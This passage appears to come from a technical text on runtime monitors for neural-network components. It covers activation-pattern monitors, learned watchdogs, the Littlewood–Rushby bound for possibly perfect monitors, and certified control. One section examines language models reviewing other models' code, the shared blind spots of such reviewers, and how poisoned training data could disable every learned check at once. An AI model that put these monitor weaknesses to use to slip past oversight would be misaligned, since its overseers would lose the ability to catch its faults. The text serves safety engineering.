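In operation, the monitor compares the pattern that each new image produces with the list for the class the network chose. It raises an alarm if the list contains neither that pattern nor a close one. Engineers decide how many neurons may differ for a pattern to count as close. In an illustration by Cheng and colleagues, the network classifies a scooter as a car, and the unfamiliar pattern triggers an alarm.

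One test of the method used German traffic signs, with a monitor for the stop sign only. The network misread 3.27 percent of the validation images. When the monitor accepted only exact matches, it raised an alarm on 32.92 percent of images, and the network had misread about a tenth of those. When the monitor allowed three neurons to differ, it raised an alarm on 4.58 percent of images, and the network had misread about 55 percent of those.

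These figures leave out the errors that raised no alarm. Cheng and colleagues also tested a network that read handwritten digits and got 1.19 percent of them wrong. Here the published rates are enough to calculate the share of errors that the monitor caught:

| Neurons that may differ | Images with an alarm | Alarms that were real errors | Errors caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
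| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

The setting with the most credible alarms missed 84 percent of the errors.

The lookup is ordinary code, and Cheng and colleagues stress that a pattern it flags as new really is new. But the monitor can still flag a correct answer or miss a wrong one. If a scooter switches on the same neurons as a car, its pattern is on the list and the monitor raises no alarm. The monitor's only information about the image is what the component extracted from it, so an image that misleads the component can easily mislead the monitor too.

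A monitor that works on the raw input avoids this dependence. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) started with a classifier that read speed-limit signs with 98 percent accuracy. They combined five strengths of artificial haze with five of blur, applied the 25 combinations to 4,110 test images, and measured the classifier's accuracy for each combination. An accuracy of at least 70 percent counted as normal operation. Between 40 and 70 percent, the car would have to limit its speed, and below 40 percent it would have to stop or hand over to a person. They then trained a second network to predict from the image alone which of these three levels applied, and it was correct 92 percent of the time.

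Fifteen of the 25 combinations counted as normal operation, so a monitor that always output "normal" would have been correct 60 percent of the time. The researchers also shuffled the altered images before splitting them into training and test sets, so versions of the same photograph ended up in both, which made the test easier than real driving. The monitor predicts how reliable the classifier is under current conditions, not whether the classifier has misread a particular sign. In conditions that count as normal, the classifier may misread up to 30 percent of signs without triggering an alarm.

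Vardal and colleagues' monitor can warn of haze and blur because its designers thought of those conditions, the only ones they tested. Low sun or a half-covered sign might mislead the classifier, but the monitor receives the same image and, like the classifier, was not trained on such cases.

Hobbs and colleagues tested a learned watchdog on data from a satellite in orbit. A neural network steered the small satellite to keep its sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. The watchdog, BetterNet, is a statistical model fitted to simulated flights. It uses the network's internal values to estimate how likely the network is to meet both requirements. The estimate began to fall after about 900 seconds, almost six minutes before the satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds.

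The network had correctly turned the satellite away as the Sun moved towards the target. Once the Sun is less than 15 degrees from the target, no direction meets both requirements, and a conventional program could calculate that moment from the orbit. The result comes from a single flight case, and a separate outlier score from BetterNet confirmed that this case closely resembled the simulations. An effect missing from the simulations could mislead both the controller and the watchdog. If a faulty sensor delivered plausible but wrong values, the values inside the network would look ordinary and BetterNet would not detect the fault.

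Hobbs and colleagues follow the watchdog with separate guardrails that replace or modify commands before they can violate a safety limit, though the paper leaves the guardrails' performance to future work.

### Models that check other models

Software developers increasingly use one language model to check the output of another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) examines projects in which models from one family write, review and test the code. These models have learned from the same public code, so the reviewing model tends to miss the flaws that the writing model tends to produce.

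Ghanem proposes to measure this with a coincident-failure ratio, which is the reviewer's miss rate on the writer's own flaws divided by its miss rate on independently planted flaws. A ratio of 1 means the two models fail independently. If a reviewer misses 10 percent of planted flaws and 40 percent of the writer's, the ratio is 4, and a test with only planted flaws would have suggested 90 percent coverage when the real figure is 60 percent.

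Ghanem cites several experiments in which models failed together. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, running 23 models, write 48 versions of one program. Many versions failed on the same inputs, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. A majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In a larger experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, with twelve models and 224 problems, a vote among five versions improved results less than half as much as it would have if the versions had failed independently. Goel and colleagues found that the errors of different models become more alike as the models become more capable. None of these experiments covers writing, reviewing and testing together, and Ghanem presents the claim about all three as a hypothesis.

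Using models from different vendors makes learned checks only partly independent of one another, because the vendors train on overlapping data. Conventional tools are more independent. A program that detects memory errors while code runs doesn't depend on that data, although it covers only the faults it was written to detect. An attacker who corrupts the shared training data could disable every learned check at once, so Ghanem wants something outside the models to have the authority to halt everything. A deterministic watchdog can trigger the halt, provided that a person is responsible for its settings.

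The chain of monitors could also end in a person. People do not share a model's training, but they can come to rely on the model's judgment. Ghanem reports a study in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Even experts stop checking automation that is almost always right. No person could approve a drone's commands several times a second. For decisions at that speed, Ghanem wants people to set limits beforehand and to let the machine act alone only where people can reverse the result.

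### Learned monitors as middle layers

Nuclear power plants use some monitors that reduce risk but are not the basis of the safety guarantee. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a control system that runs the plant, a limitation system that intervenes to keep it running within safe limits, and a shutdown system that stops it if necessary. Engineers base the safety guarantee on the shutdown system. The limitation system almost certainly makes shutdowns less frequent, which is valuable because an emergency shutdown is disruptive and expensive.

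All three systems run conventional software, but Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar arrangement for self-driving cars. One learned system drives, a different learned system focuses on safety, and a conventional emergency brake is the last resort. For example, the driving system might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The emergency brake, which can detect obstructions but not classify them, would stop the car abruptly at close range. The safety system would also treat the object as an obstruction, but early enough to change lanes.

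The learned safety system is less useful if it takes its list of objects from the driving system, because both systems then miss any pedestrian who is not on the list. Separate sensors or separately trained perception can reduce this risk. But Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply the two failure rates and conclude that systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. No feasible test can show that they are, and some scenes are hard for every system.

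Engineers should therefore calculate the whole system's safety as if the learned middle layer did not exist. In an example with invented numbers, a fleet's driving system proposes 1,000 dangerous manoeuvres a year, and the middle layer stops 900 of them, leaving 100 for the emergency brake. If a change of season makes the middle layer useless, the brake must handle all 1,000. A safety claim based on 1,000 still holds, although passengers will experience far more emergency stops.

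A learned monitor can make a system work better and greatly reduce how often the last monitor has to act. But if the safety target is too strict to confirm by testing, a learned monitor can be the last one in the chain only if someone has proved that it meets an exact specification. Even when the last monitor is a conventional one, the learned layers are in practice the last protection against any danger it misses, such as a sideways collision when that monitor is an automatic brake. Engineers can claim only as much safety against those dangers as tests of the learned layers support.

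## Why a simple monitor can be trusted without a further monitor

Programmers make mistakes in conventional monitors too, so these monitors also seem to need monitors of their own. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give a reason why a further monitor can be unnecessary. They start with a system of two channels, such as two devices that can each shut down a nuclear reactor. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, meaning an occasion on which it has to act. How often that happens is easy to bound if one channel is simple enough to contain no faults at all, but very hard to estimate if both are complex.

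### Two complex channels

Suppose channels A and B each fail on one demand in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both would fail on one demand in a million. But demands that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other. Say one demand in 300 is hard, and each channel fails on 30 percent of the hard demands and on none of the others. Each channel still fails on one demand in 1,000. But whenever A fails, the demand must be hard, so B has a 30 percent chance of failing too. Both channels therefore fail on 3 demands in 10,000, 300 times as often as if the failures were independent.

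For the general formula, let θA(x) and θB(x) be the probabilities that programs developed in the manner of A and B fail on demand x. Their averages over all demands are pA and pB. If the two programs fail independently on any one given demand, then

P(both fail) = average of θA(x) × θB(x) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance, Cov, is positive when demands that are hard for A are usually hard for B. In the example, it is 0.000299, while the product pA × pB is only 0.000001.

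The second channel still helps, since the pair fails less than a third as often as A alone, but it is hard to know how much it helps. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, think measuring the dependence is about as hard as testing the whole pair as one system, which takes too long when the target is strict. Covariance can in theory be negative, but they know of no way to establish this with high confidence for a particular system.

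### The bound for a possibly perfect monitor

Now let channel B be a monitor simple enough to count as possibly perfect. Littlewood and Rushby work with the probability q that it is imperfect, meaning that it has at least one fault that can make it fail critically. Let p be the probability that the component, channel A, fails on a randomly chosen demand. There are four cases:

| Component on this demand | Monitor | Probability | Does the system fail? |
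|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Perfect | (1 − p)(1 − q) | No |
| Works | Imperfect | (1 − p)q | No |
| Fails | Perfect | p(1 − q) | No |
| Fails | Imperfect | pq | Assume that it does |

Only the last case can lead to a system failure, so

P(system fails) ≤ p × q.

The assumption in the last row is deliberately pessimistic. A monitor with one small fault would probably still catch most of the component's failures, but Littlewood and Rushby treat it as if it missed every one. This removes the covariance from the problem, because the monitor cannot do worse than miss every failure, however closely its own failures coincide with the component's.

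The probabilities in the table also depend on multiplying p by q, which would be wrong for two complex channels. If channel B fails on a demand, that demand is probably a hard one, and A is more likely to fail on it too. Imperfection is different because it is a property of the whole program. The monitor either had a fault or didn't before the demand arrived, and knowing which gives no information about how hard the demand is. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, compare this to drawing independently from two urns, one of demands and one of programs.

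If p and q are both 1 in 1,000, the system fails at most once in a million demands. Assuming independence would have given the same figure for the two complex channels, but there it was wrong by a factor of 300.

The argument requires perfection. A weaker property such as "proved correct" is not enough, because a program that meets its specification can still fail if the specification is wrong. The third row of the table would then no longer be a certain "no".

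The bound is an average over monitors that engineers might have produced with the same care. On the pessimistic assumption, 999 of 1,000 such monitors stop every failure and one stops none. If a manufacturer installs the same monitor in a whole fleet, there is therefore a 1 in 1,000 chance that it protects none of the aircraft. The advantage of a claim of perfection is that it covers any length of service. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) point out in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* that 99 percent confidence in surviving 100 demands requires a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 per demand, and 1,000 demands require about 1 in 100,000. Someone who is 99 percent confident that a program is perfect can be equally confident that it will survive a million demands.

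### Sizewell B

The idea came from work in the early 1990s, when one of the two researchers helped assess the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The station's primary protection system ran about 100,000 lines of code, because it also tested its own hardware and managed its spare parts. Nobody thought it plausible that so much software was free of faults, so the system was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. In October 1991, according to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a minister told Parliament that the nuclear inspectorate would not let the software operate until the plant's operator had made an acceptable safety case.

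The secondary system was hard-wired, did much less and needed no software to work. Either system could shut the reactor down. An assessor might well have believed that the secondary design contained no faults, but had no accepted way to combine that belief with the primary system's failure rate of 1 in 1,000 demands. With the bound, an assessor who gives the secondary system a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect can conclude that the two together fail at most once in 100,000 demands, before any allowance for causes that affect both.

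Reactor designers still use this arrangement. The Rolls-Royce small reactor has a hard-wired protection system alongside its main one, and the British nuclear regulator, ONR, saw strong potential for independence in the design. For an earlier design, the UK EPR, ONR wanted a demonstration that an added backup differed from the computer-based safety systems, and a justification of their claimed combined reliability. Zhao and colleagues report that this claim was one failure in a billion demands.

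### Continuous monitoring

A learned controller does not wait for demands. It works all the time and fails dangerously at some rate λ per hour. In any short interval, the probability that it fails and the monitor misses the failure is at most the probability that it fails, multiplied by the probability q₁ that the monitor has a fault which can make it miss failures. Dividing by the length of the interval turns this into a rate. Littlewood and Rushby then add a term s₁ for failures that arise in anything the component and the monitor share:

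rate of missed failures ≤ s₁ + λ × q₁.

Suppose the component fails once in 10,000 hours, the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, and shared failures occur once in 100 million hours. The rate of missed failures is then at most 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 1.1 in 10 million hours.

Here q₁ replaces 1 − c in the earlier formula for a monitor with coverage c. Engineers would need about 3,000 dangerous failures to establish 99.9 percent coverage by testing, whereas they get the value of q₁ mainly by examining the monitor.

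Littlewood and Rushby had conventional software in mind for the component too. But their derivation uses only the component's failure rate, so it applies to a learned component if engineers can measure that rate under real operating conditions. Engineers also have to make sure that the rate does not depend on the monitor's faults. That independence is doubtful if the component was trained with the monitor in place.

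A further monitor that watched the first would help little in this example, because it could reduce only the 10⁻⁷ that comes from imperfection, not the shared failures. Engineers also could not simply multiply the two monitors' probabilities of imperfection, because the same misunderstanding could have caused a fault in both. One monitor is enough once the bound is below the target.

For a target of one failure in a billion hours, designers can't yet trust a simple monitor without a further monitor. The simple monitor's probability of imperfection would have to be below 1 in 100,000, but Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible. Shared failures would also have to be rarer than one in a billion hours.

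### Common causes and claim limits

The shared term can easily dominate. If the component and monitor share a sensor that delivers a plausible false value once in 100,000 hours, the bound can't fall below 10⁻⁵ per hour, however good the monitor's code is. Sensor software can cause the same problem. In 2008, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because of a poor algorithm for removing spikes from angle-of-attack readings. That software had no differently designed backup, and Littlewood and Rushby cite it as a sign that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system.

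People can also introduce a common cause by misunderstanding what the system has to do, before anyone writes code. For two-channel protection systems, Littlewood and Rushby cover all such doubts with one probability, s, which makes the total s + p × q. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for s, 10⁻³ for p and 10⁻² for q, so the total is 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of it from common causes. If p and q were each reduced to 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵.

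Littlewood and Rushby base their value for s on a British practice called a claim limit. Assessors commonly refuse to credit any system with a failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, whatever the calculation shows, because some doubt about the basic requirements always remains. By that standard, a claim of one in a billion, like that for the UK EPR, deserves suspicion. Littlewood and Rushby also consider that their method may be too crude for such targets, because s has to account for several kinds of doubt at once.

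They are more optimistic about monitors. A monitor checks a simple safety property, whereas the component carries out a complicated task, and designers can keep shared mechanisms few and well tested. That makes a small s₁ plausible, but designers have to justify it for each design. Testing cannot confirm a rate as low as one shared failure in 100 million hours, so the 10⁻⁸ in the example would have to come from a detailed analysis of sensors, power supplies and everything else the two parts share.

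### The cost of false alarms

False alarms are a danger that the system didn't have before it had a monitor. Let q₂ be the probability that it has a fault which can cause false alarms, a the rate of false alarms if it has one, and s₂ the rate of false alarms from shared mechanisms. With K₁ as the cost of a missed failure and K₂ as the cost of a false alarm, Littlewood and Rushby obtain

risk per hour ≤ K₁ × (s₁ + λ × q₁) + K₂ × (s₂ + a × q₂).

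The monitor can miss a failure only if the component fails first, which is rare, so a modest q₁ is enough. But it can raise a false alarm even when the component is working correctly. If false alarms have serious consequences, engineers have to argue that q₂ is very small, perhaps one in a million, or show by testing that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise a false alarm.

Suppose testing supports a rate a of one false alarm in 1,000 hours, and q₂ is 1 in 1,000. Ignoring s₂, the bound on false alarms is one in a million hours, about nine times the bound on missed failures in the example above. If a false alarm does a tenth as much harm as a missed failure, the two contribute about equally to the risk.

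The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. Pilots lose a few minutes running a checklist after a false fuel warning, but an unneeded automatic reset can do much more harm.

### American Airlines Flight 903

On 12 May 1997, an Airbus A300 flying from Boston to Miami slowed too much after levelling off at 16,000 feet. The stall warning sounded, and the aircraft rolled steeply left and right and fell more than 3,000 feet. One passenger was seriously hurt. During the upset, the main flight displays disappeared for two to three seconds, "when the situation was at its gravest", according to the first officer.

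The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the US accident investigators to the aviation regulator, describes a monitor that rejected accurate data. The computers that draw the cockpit displays also check for unreliable data. If the roll angle changes by more than 40 degrees per second, for example, they reset themselves and run a self-test for several seconds. The rule is meant to keep false readings off the screens, but the flight recorder showed that the aircraft really had rolled faster than that. The reset left the pilots with only the standby instruments when they most needed the displays. The NTSB asked for new software that would not reset the displays during an upset.

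The monitor met its specification, so a proof of its code would have succeeded. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that there is little point in demanding a nearly perfect monitor if the condition it checks is a poor sign of the event that matters. The match between condition and event varies from case to case, so they measure it as a reliability, separately from perfection. They doubt that anyone could have built a much better monitor from the data available in that part of the aircraft, and think a monitor was probably the wrong solution there. They also discuss a fuel emergency on an Airbus A340, in which a poorly chosen condition contributed to the opposite error, a warning that never reached the crew.

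A poor match also weakens the bound on missed failures, because the bound covers only failures that violate the monitored condition. For example, a sideways collision may not violate the condition checked by an emergency brake that monitors the road ahead. If one dangerous failure in ten leaves the condition intact in the running example, those failures alone occur once per 100,000 hours, about 90 times the bound of 1.1 per 10 million hours.

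### Where the probability of perfection comes from

A given monitor either has a critical fault or has none, but Zhao and colleagues give two ways to interpret the probability that it is perfect. The probability can express how strongly an assessor believes the monitor is perfect, or it can be the frequency of perfect programs among all those that this kind of team might have written for this problem by this method. On the frequency reading, engineers could learn about q from earlier products of the same process. But they never know for certain which of those products were perfect, only which have run for a long time without failing.

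Evidence for a particular monitor comes from testing, formal verification and the simplicity of its design. If the final tests reveal a critical failure, Littlewood and Rushby would replace the whole channel. They admit that nobody has experience in assessing the probability that a monitor will never fail.

The operating record of aircraft software only loosely constrains estimates of the probability that the software is imperfect. When Rushby examined that record in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, it included several incidents but no crashes. The verification that regulators require may reduce the probability of imperfection to less than one in a billion. Or it may reduce it to only 1 in 10,000, and the extensive testing, for which manufacturers claim no credit, accounts for the rest of the reliability. Rushby does not know which is true, and the two values differ by a factor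 of 100,000.

A reviewer of the 2017 work by Zhao and colleagues doubted that assessors who face legal consequences would commit to such figures. Zhao and colleagues reply that their method requires only the minimum that any usable claim needs, and that an assessor who cannot supply even that should not make a claim. This is a fair answer, but it means the argument gives no number when the evidence is thin. Strigini (2025) adds that expensive analyses in support of tiny accident probabilities have often turned out wrong, and that even the best people cannot be fully confident in such a figure.

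### When doubts about component and monitor are linked

The bound p × q holds for known values of p and q. An assessor has only beliefs about these values, and one belief may depend on the other. If the component fails surprisingly often in tests, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the task, and may then trust their monitor less too.

In an example with invented numbers, the assessor is 99 percent sure that p and q are both 1 in 1,000, but sees a 1 percent chance of a misunderstanding that makes both 1 in 10. The average of each is about 2 in 1,000, and multiplying the averages gives 4 in a million. The correct average of the product is 101 in a million, about 25 times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the misunderstanding.

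Littlewood and Rushby put such doubts into the shared term. Littlewood and Povyakalo showed how to avoid estimating the link. If an assessor is 95 percent confident that p is below 10⁻⁵ and 95 percent confident that q is below 10⁻², they can be at least 90 percent confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁷. The 10⁻⁷ is the product of the two bounds. The remaining doubt is at most the sum of the two 5 percent doubts, because the combined claim can be false only if at least one of the separate claims is false.

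With no further information about the remaining 10 percent, the worst case is a system that always fails, and the bound on the average failure probability becomes about 5 percent, which is useless. If the assessor is also certain that p is at most 10⁻³ and q at most 10⁻¹, the bound drops to one in 100,000. A firm worst-case limit on each value can therefore be more useful than a more ambitious claim held with 95 percent confidence.

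### "Quasi-perfect" monitors

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, worked out how much failure-free running should raise confidence that a monitor is perfect when assessors can state only a few of their prior beliefs. In the worst case, confidence does not rise at all, even after endless successful tests, because a monitor with an extremely small failure probability would have passed them too.

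For practical purposes, that monitor would do just as well. The 2017 paper by Zhao and colleagues therefore calls a monitor quasi-perfect if its failure probability per demand is at most some tiny number ε. A reactor protection system with two demands a year for 50 years would need an ε of about 1 in 10,000 for a 99 percent chance of never failing. If q is now the probability that the monitor is not even quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

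P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − q) + p × q.

The added term covers the case where a quasi-perfect monitor happens to fail at the same moment as the component. When ε = 0, the formula reduces to the original bound.

In an illustration with ε at one in a million, the assessor begins 95 percent confident that at least 90 percent of such programs are perfect. Failure-free demands then reduce the upper limit on q as follows:

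| Demands without failure | Limit on q, perfect | Limit on q, quasi-perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 100,000 | 0.028 | 0.025 |
| 10 million | 0.028 | 0.0000013 |

Quasi-perfection helps only once the number of demands is well above 1/ε, and Zhao and colleagues concede that realistic amounts of testing bring modest gains. A demand in this model is a whole episode, from the moment the system leaves safe operation until it is safe again, and the episodes must be independent of one another. A drone's monitor that makes ten checks a second completes 10 million checks in 12 days, but each check does not count as a separate demand.

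### Why a learned monitor does not qualify

The monitor lowers the bound only through the probability that it is perfect. For a network that evaluates camera images, this probability is close to zero. With q₁ = 1, the bound is s₁ + λ, no better than with no monitor. The learned monitor may still catch most failures, but that does not lower the bound.

Requiring a learned monitor to be only quasi-perfect doesn't help much. Engineers would still have to show that it misses fewer than, say, one failure in a million, and without an exact specification they could do so only by testing it on an enormous number of failures. If they can prove that a small network meets an exact specification, it can have a credible probability of perfection, just as program code can.

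With other learned monitors, engineers again have two fallible channels and an unknown covariance, which is probably positive. In *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, Littlewood and Povyakalo describe a common informal remedy. Engineers choose pessimistic failure rates for both channels and multiply them, hoping that the pessimism outweighs the dependence. Zhao and colleagues object that the two can't be compared this way, because nobody knows how much pessimism is enough. In the example with two complex channels, each failure rate would have to be more than 17 times too high.

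A conventional monitor also loses the benefit of the bound if it shares learned perception with the component, because perception errors then count toward the shared term s₁. If the perception network misses an obstacle once in 10,000 hours, the bound cannot fall below that rate, even when the emergency brake's code is perfect.

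## How monitor code is kept small and proved correct

A monitor usually starts from a safety claim such as "the drone must not drift off its planned track unnoticed". This claim is too vague to prove because it doesn't specify how far counts as drifting or how soon somebody has to notice. Engineers therefore turn it into an exact property, write a program, and prove that the program has the property. They must also show that the compiled binary, the machine instructions that the processor executes, behaves like the program. An error at any of these steps can make the monitor imperfect.

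### Three samples in a row

Suppose a conventional navigation program measures the drone's distance from its track ten times a second, with negative numbers for deviations to the left. The limit is 5 metres on either side. A single reading over the limit may be noise, so the engineers want an alarm only after three in a row. If noise pushed one reading in 1,000 over the limit, a monitor that reacted to single readings would raise a false alarm about every 100 seconds. Waiting for three in a row would reduce that to about one every three years if noise affected each reading independently, but often it doesn't, because a burst of interference can easily outlast three readings.

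The exact property is that, after each sample, the alarm is on if and only if this sample and the two before it were all over the limit. "If and only if" matters, because a program that left the alarm on permanently would never miss a deviation. This program has the property:

```
count = 0                        (once, at start-up)

for each new sample d:
    if -limit <= d <= limit:
        count = 0
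    else if count < 3:
        count = count + 1
    alarm = (count == 3)
```

The program tests whether a sample is within the limit and treats everything else as over it. This matters when a broken sensor returns "not a number", a special value that computers use for results such as zero divided by zero. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with that value is false, so a program that instead tested whether the sample was over the limit would accept the broken reading and reset the count to zero.

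The count has four possible values and each sample is either within the limit or over it, which makes eight transitions:

| Count before | After a sample within the limit | After a sample over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, alarm off | 1, alarm off |
| 1 | 0, alarm off | 2, alarm off |
| 2 | 0, alarm off | 3, alarm on |
| 3 | 0, alarm off | 3, alarm on |

A person can check all eight transitions by eye. To show that they satisfy the property, let r be the length of the current run of samples over the limit. The count always equals the smaller of r and 3, by induction on the number of samples. At start-up, r and the count are both 0. A sample within the limit resets both to 0. A sample over the limit raises r by one and, unless the count is already 3, raises the count by one too. Every transition therefore preserves the relation, so it holds after any number of samples. The alarm is on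 exactly when the count is 3, which means exactly when r is at least 3.

Engineers also have to prove that the program finishes in time and that its numbers stay in range. The work for each sample contains no loops or waiting, so they can add up the worst-case times of the instructions on the longest path and compare the total with the 100 milliseconds available. The count cannot overflow because it never exceeds 3. If an 8-bit counter instead kept counting past 3, with the alarm on whenever it was 3 or more, it would jump from 255 to 0 after 25.6 seconds of continuous deviation and the alarm would briefly stop. A 20-second test would not reveal this error.

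A compiler can introduce errors, but this program is so small that we can check its binary directly. If each sample is a 32-bit number, there are about 4.3 billion possible samples and four possible counts, which makes about 17 billion cases. At ten million cases a second, a computer can run the binary on all of them in about half an hour.

Even then, the drone can be in trouble without triggering the alarm. If the navigation program wrongly places the drone on its track, the measured deviation is zero. If the data link freezes and the monitor keeps reading an old value of 0.4 metres, the count stays at 0. The engineers could add a time stamp to each sample and treat any sample older than 200 milliseconds as over the limit, but they would have to anticipate this problem and extend the property and the proof. Radiation can also flip a bit in the memory that holds the count. Finally, the engineers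 may have chosen a poor alarm condition. If the drone swings so that every two samples over the limit are followed by one within it, it spends two thirds of its time off track and never triggers the alarm.

### Generating a monitor from its property

Engineers can also write the property in a formal language and have a runtime verification tool generate the monitor, instead of writing the program by hand. For "over the limit now, one sample ago and two samples ago", the generated program could store the results for the previous two samples as two bits. That again makes four states and eight transitions, with no counter that could overflow.

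Generating a monitor's code from a property avoids mistakes in translating the property by hand, which is useful when a system has dozens of properties or they change often. A generated monitor would still miss the swinging drone, however. People also have to trust the generator as they trust a compiler, unless it produces a proof that a separate program can check.

A vehicle's monitor must check a property that includes physics, because a command is acceptable only if the vehicle will still be safe after carrying it out. Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022), in *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*, built such a monitor for a simulated racing car. A neural network, trained to imitate a conventional steering program, drove the car from one waypoint to the next.

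One part of the monitor comes from theorem proving. Earlier work had described the car's motion in equations and used a program called KeYmaera X to prove that any command that meets a certain arithmetic condition keeps the waypoint reachable at the desired speed. Another tool, ModelPlex, turns the proved model into a monitor automatically. The difficult reasoning happens once, before the drive, and the monitor then only has to insert the current numbers. The geometric part of the condition is

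|k(x² + y² − ε²)/2 − y| < ε, with |k|ε ≤ 1.

Here the waypoint lies x metres ahead of the car and y metres to its left, k is the curvature of the commanded path (one divided by its radius), and ε is a tolerance. With ε = 0, the expression inside the bars is zero only for the circular arc that passes exactly through the waypoint. For a waypoint 4 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left, a tolerance of 0.5 metres allows left-hand curves with radii between about 5.6 and 16.7 metres.

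This condition doesn't include where the track ends, so the other part of the monitor uses reachability analysis. In every control cycle, a program called Flow* calculates boxes that contain every position the car could reach within a short time, allowing for uncertainty about its state and commands. If a box overlaps an obstacle or the edge of the track, the command is unsafe. Theorem proving covers unlimited time but becomes laborious for complicated models of a car. Reachability analysis is easier to apply to those models, but it covers only a short time ahead and needs a lot of computation during the drive.

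On an L-shaped track, the network kept the car close to the centre line and no box reached the edge, yet the proved condition raised alarms at several points. Some came when the car had just passed a waypoint and the next had not arrived, others when it was correcting a deviation more gently than the model allowed. Lin and colleagues attribute the alarms to the simplified model, which leaves out effects such as wheel slip, rather than to a fault in the monitor. They therefore let the car continue when only the proved condition fails, and switch to a fallback when the reachability analysis finds danger. On two tracks with curves missing from its training data, the network alone drove off the road. With the combined monitor, the fallback steered the car back.

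The proof still holds, but it no longer determines when the fallback takes over. That now depends on Flow*, a far more complex program than an arithmetic check, and on the accuracy of its model of the car. ModelPlex can also generate a check that the car's observed motion fits the proved model. Lin and colleagues did not use this check and assumed that the tolerance covered any difference between the motion and the model.

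### Certified control

The racing car's monitor received the positions of the car and the obstacles as plain numbers, but on a public road those numbers come from learned perception. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue that a conventional monitor cannot handle this. A monitor should be simple enough to verify, and it should intervene whenever there is danger and only then. To intervene that accurately, a self-driving car's monitor seems to need complex perception, which conflicts with keeping it simple.

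In their example, a LiDAR sensor measures distances with laser pulses, and snowflakes reflect some of the pulses. A monitor that brakes when a tenth of the measured points are too close will miss a motorcycle that covers less than a tenth of the view. If engineers lower the threshold to catch the motorcycle, snow alone can trigger the brake. Software can filter out the snow, but adding it to the monitor probably makes the monitor too complex to verify.

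Jackson and colleagues leave the filtering to the complex controller and have the monitor check the result. This works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but multiplying 89 by 97 confirms the answer in one step, even if the person or program that found it is unreliable.

The controller must submit a certificate with each proposed action. The certificate contains the action, selected sensor readings as evidence that the action is safe, and sometimes an interpretation of those readings. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can leave some out but cannot alter or invent any. A small verified monitor checks the certificate and blocks the action if the check fails.

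For the action "keep driving", the evidence consists of LiDAR points. Each point shows that the straight line from the sensor to that point was clear. If enough clear lines pass through the cross-section of the lane, no large object can be standing among them. The monitor checks that

- every point is at least the stopping distance away;
- the rows of points reach from one edge of the lane to the other and from the bottom of the required area to the top;
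- the gaps between neighbouring points and between neighbouring rows do not exceed set maximums, and no point strays too far from the height of its row.

The monitor accepts the certificate when the controller removes scattered snowflakes, which leaves only small gaps, but rejects it when the controller wrongly removes a fallen branch, which leaves a gap that is too wide. The monitor does not have to distinguish snow from branches. Its guarantee relies on a short lemma: if neighbouring points on a line are never more than δ apart, and the outermost points are within δ of the ends, then every stretch longer than δ contains a point, because a stretch without one would have to fit into a gap of at most δ.

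Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor accepted the controller's certificates despite the confetti when the road beyond it was clear. When the researchers changed the controller so that it misclassified the cables as snow, the monitor rejected the controller's certificates.

The monitor has 32 lines of code, and the part of the controller that produces the certificate has 2,162, almost 70 times as many. General-purpose libraries account for 2,064 of those lines, so the code written for this task is only about three times as long as the monitor. Counting the libraries is still reasonable because a monitor that filtered the snow itself would depend on them. This controller had no learned components, so the comparison understates the difference in size for a real self-driving car.

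The form of the certificate also affects the monitor's size. In the first version, the monitor had to sort the points. Jackson and colleagues then required the controller to deliver them in order, which removed Python's sorting routine from the code that must be correct. They could then prove the monitor correct by hand with little effort, by writing down what must be true before and after each step. However, the model car had driven with the earlier version, and the proof is for a listing that uses operators Python lacks, such as "++", so a product would still need a proof of the code it runs.

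### What a valid certificate can miss

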